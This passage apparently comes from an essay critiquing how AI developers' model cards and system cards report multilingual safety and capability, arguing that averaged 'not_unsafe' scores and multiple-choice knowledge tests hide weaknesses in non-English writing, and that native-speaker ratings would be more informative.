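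Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of about 0.1 percentage points in multilingual safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which shows that safety held steady between versions. The figure doesn't show how often either model gives a harmful answer, or whether that rate differs between languages.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes test sets that cover multiple languages and discusses the scores by type of content, such as personal data. A weakness in one language could easily disappear in such an average. The measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A refusal of a Czech request would therefore pass even if it were in English or barely readable Czech. OpenAI still used this as the main measure in the corresponding tests of GPT-5.6.

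The multilingual scores that developers publish often come from knowledge tests, which don't measure how well a model writes in another language. A list of results posted on Hacker News gives 93.2% on Global-MMLU and over 90% on two other multilingual tests for the models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* measures multilingual performance with MMMLU, which has questions in 14 languages. The scoring program looks for the word "Answer" in the language of the question and reads the option the model chose, so the quality of the writing doesn't affect the score.

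Cohere's researchers have come closer to measuring writing, since Aakanksha and colleagues reported GPT-4's preferences between whole answers alongside harm in six languages.

Ratings by native speakers would be more informative and need not be expensive. The raters in the Norwegian study worked 75 to 100 hours in total, and a large developer could afford that for dozens of languages.
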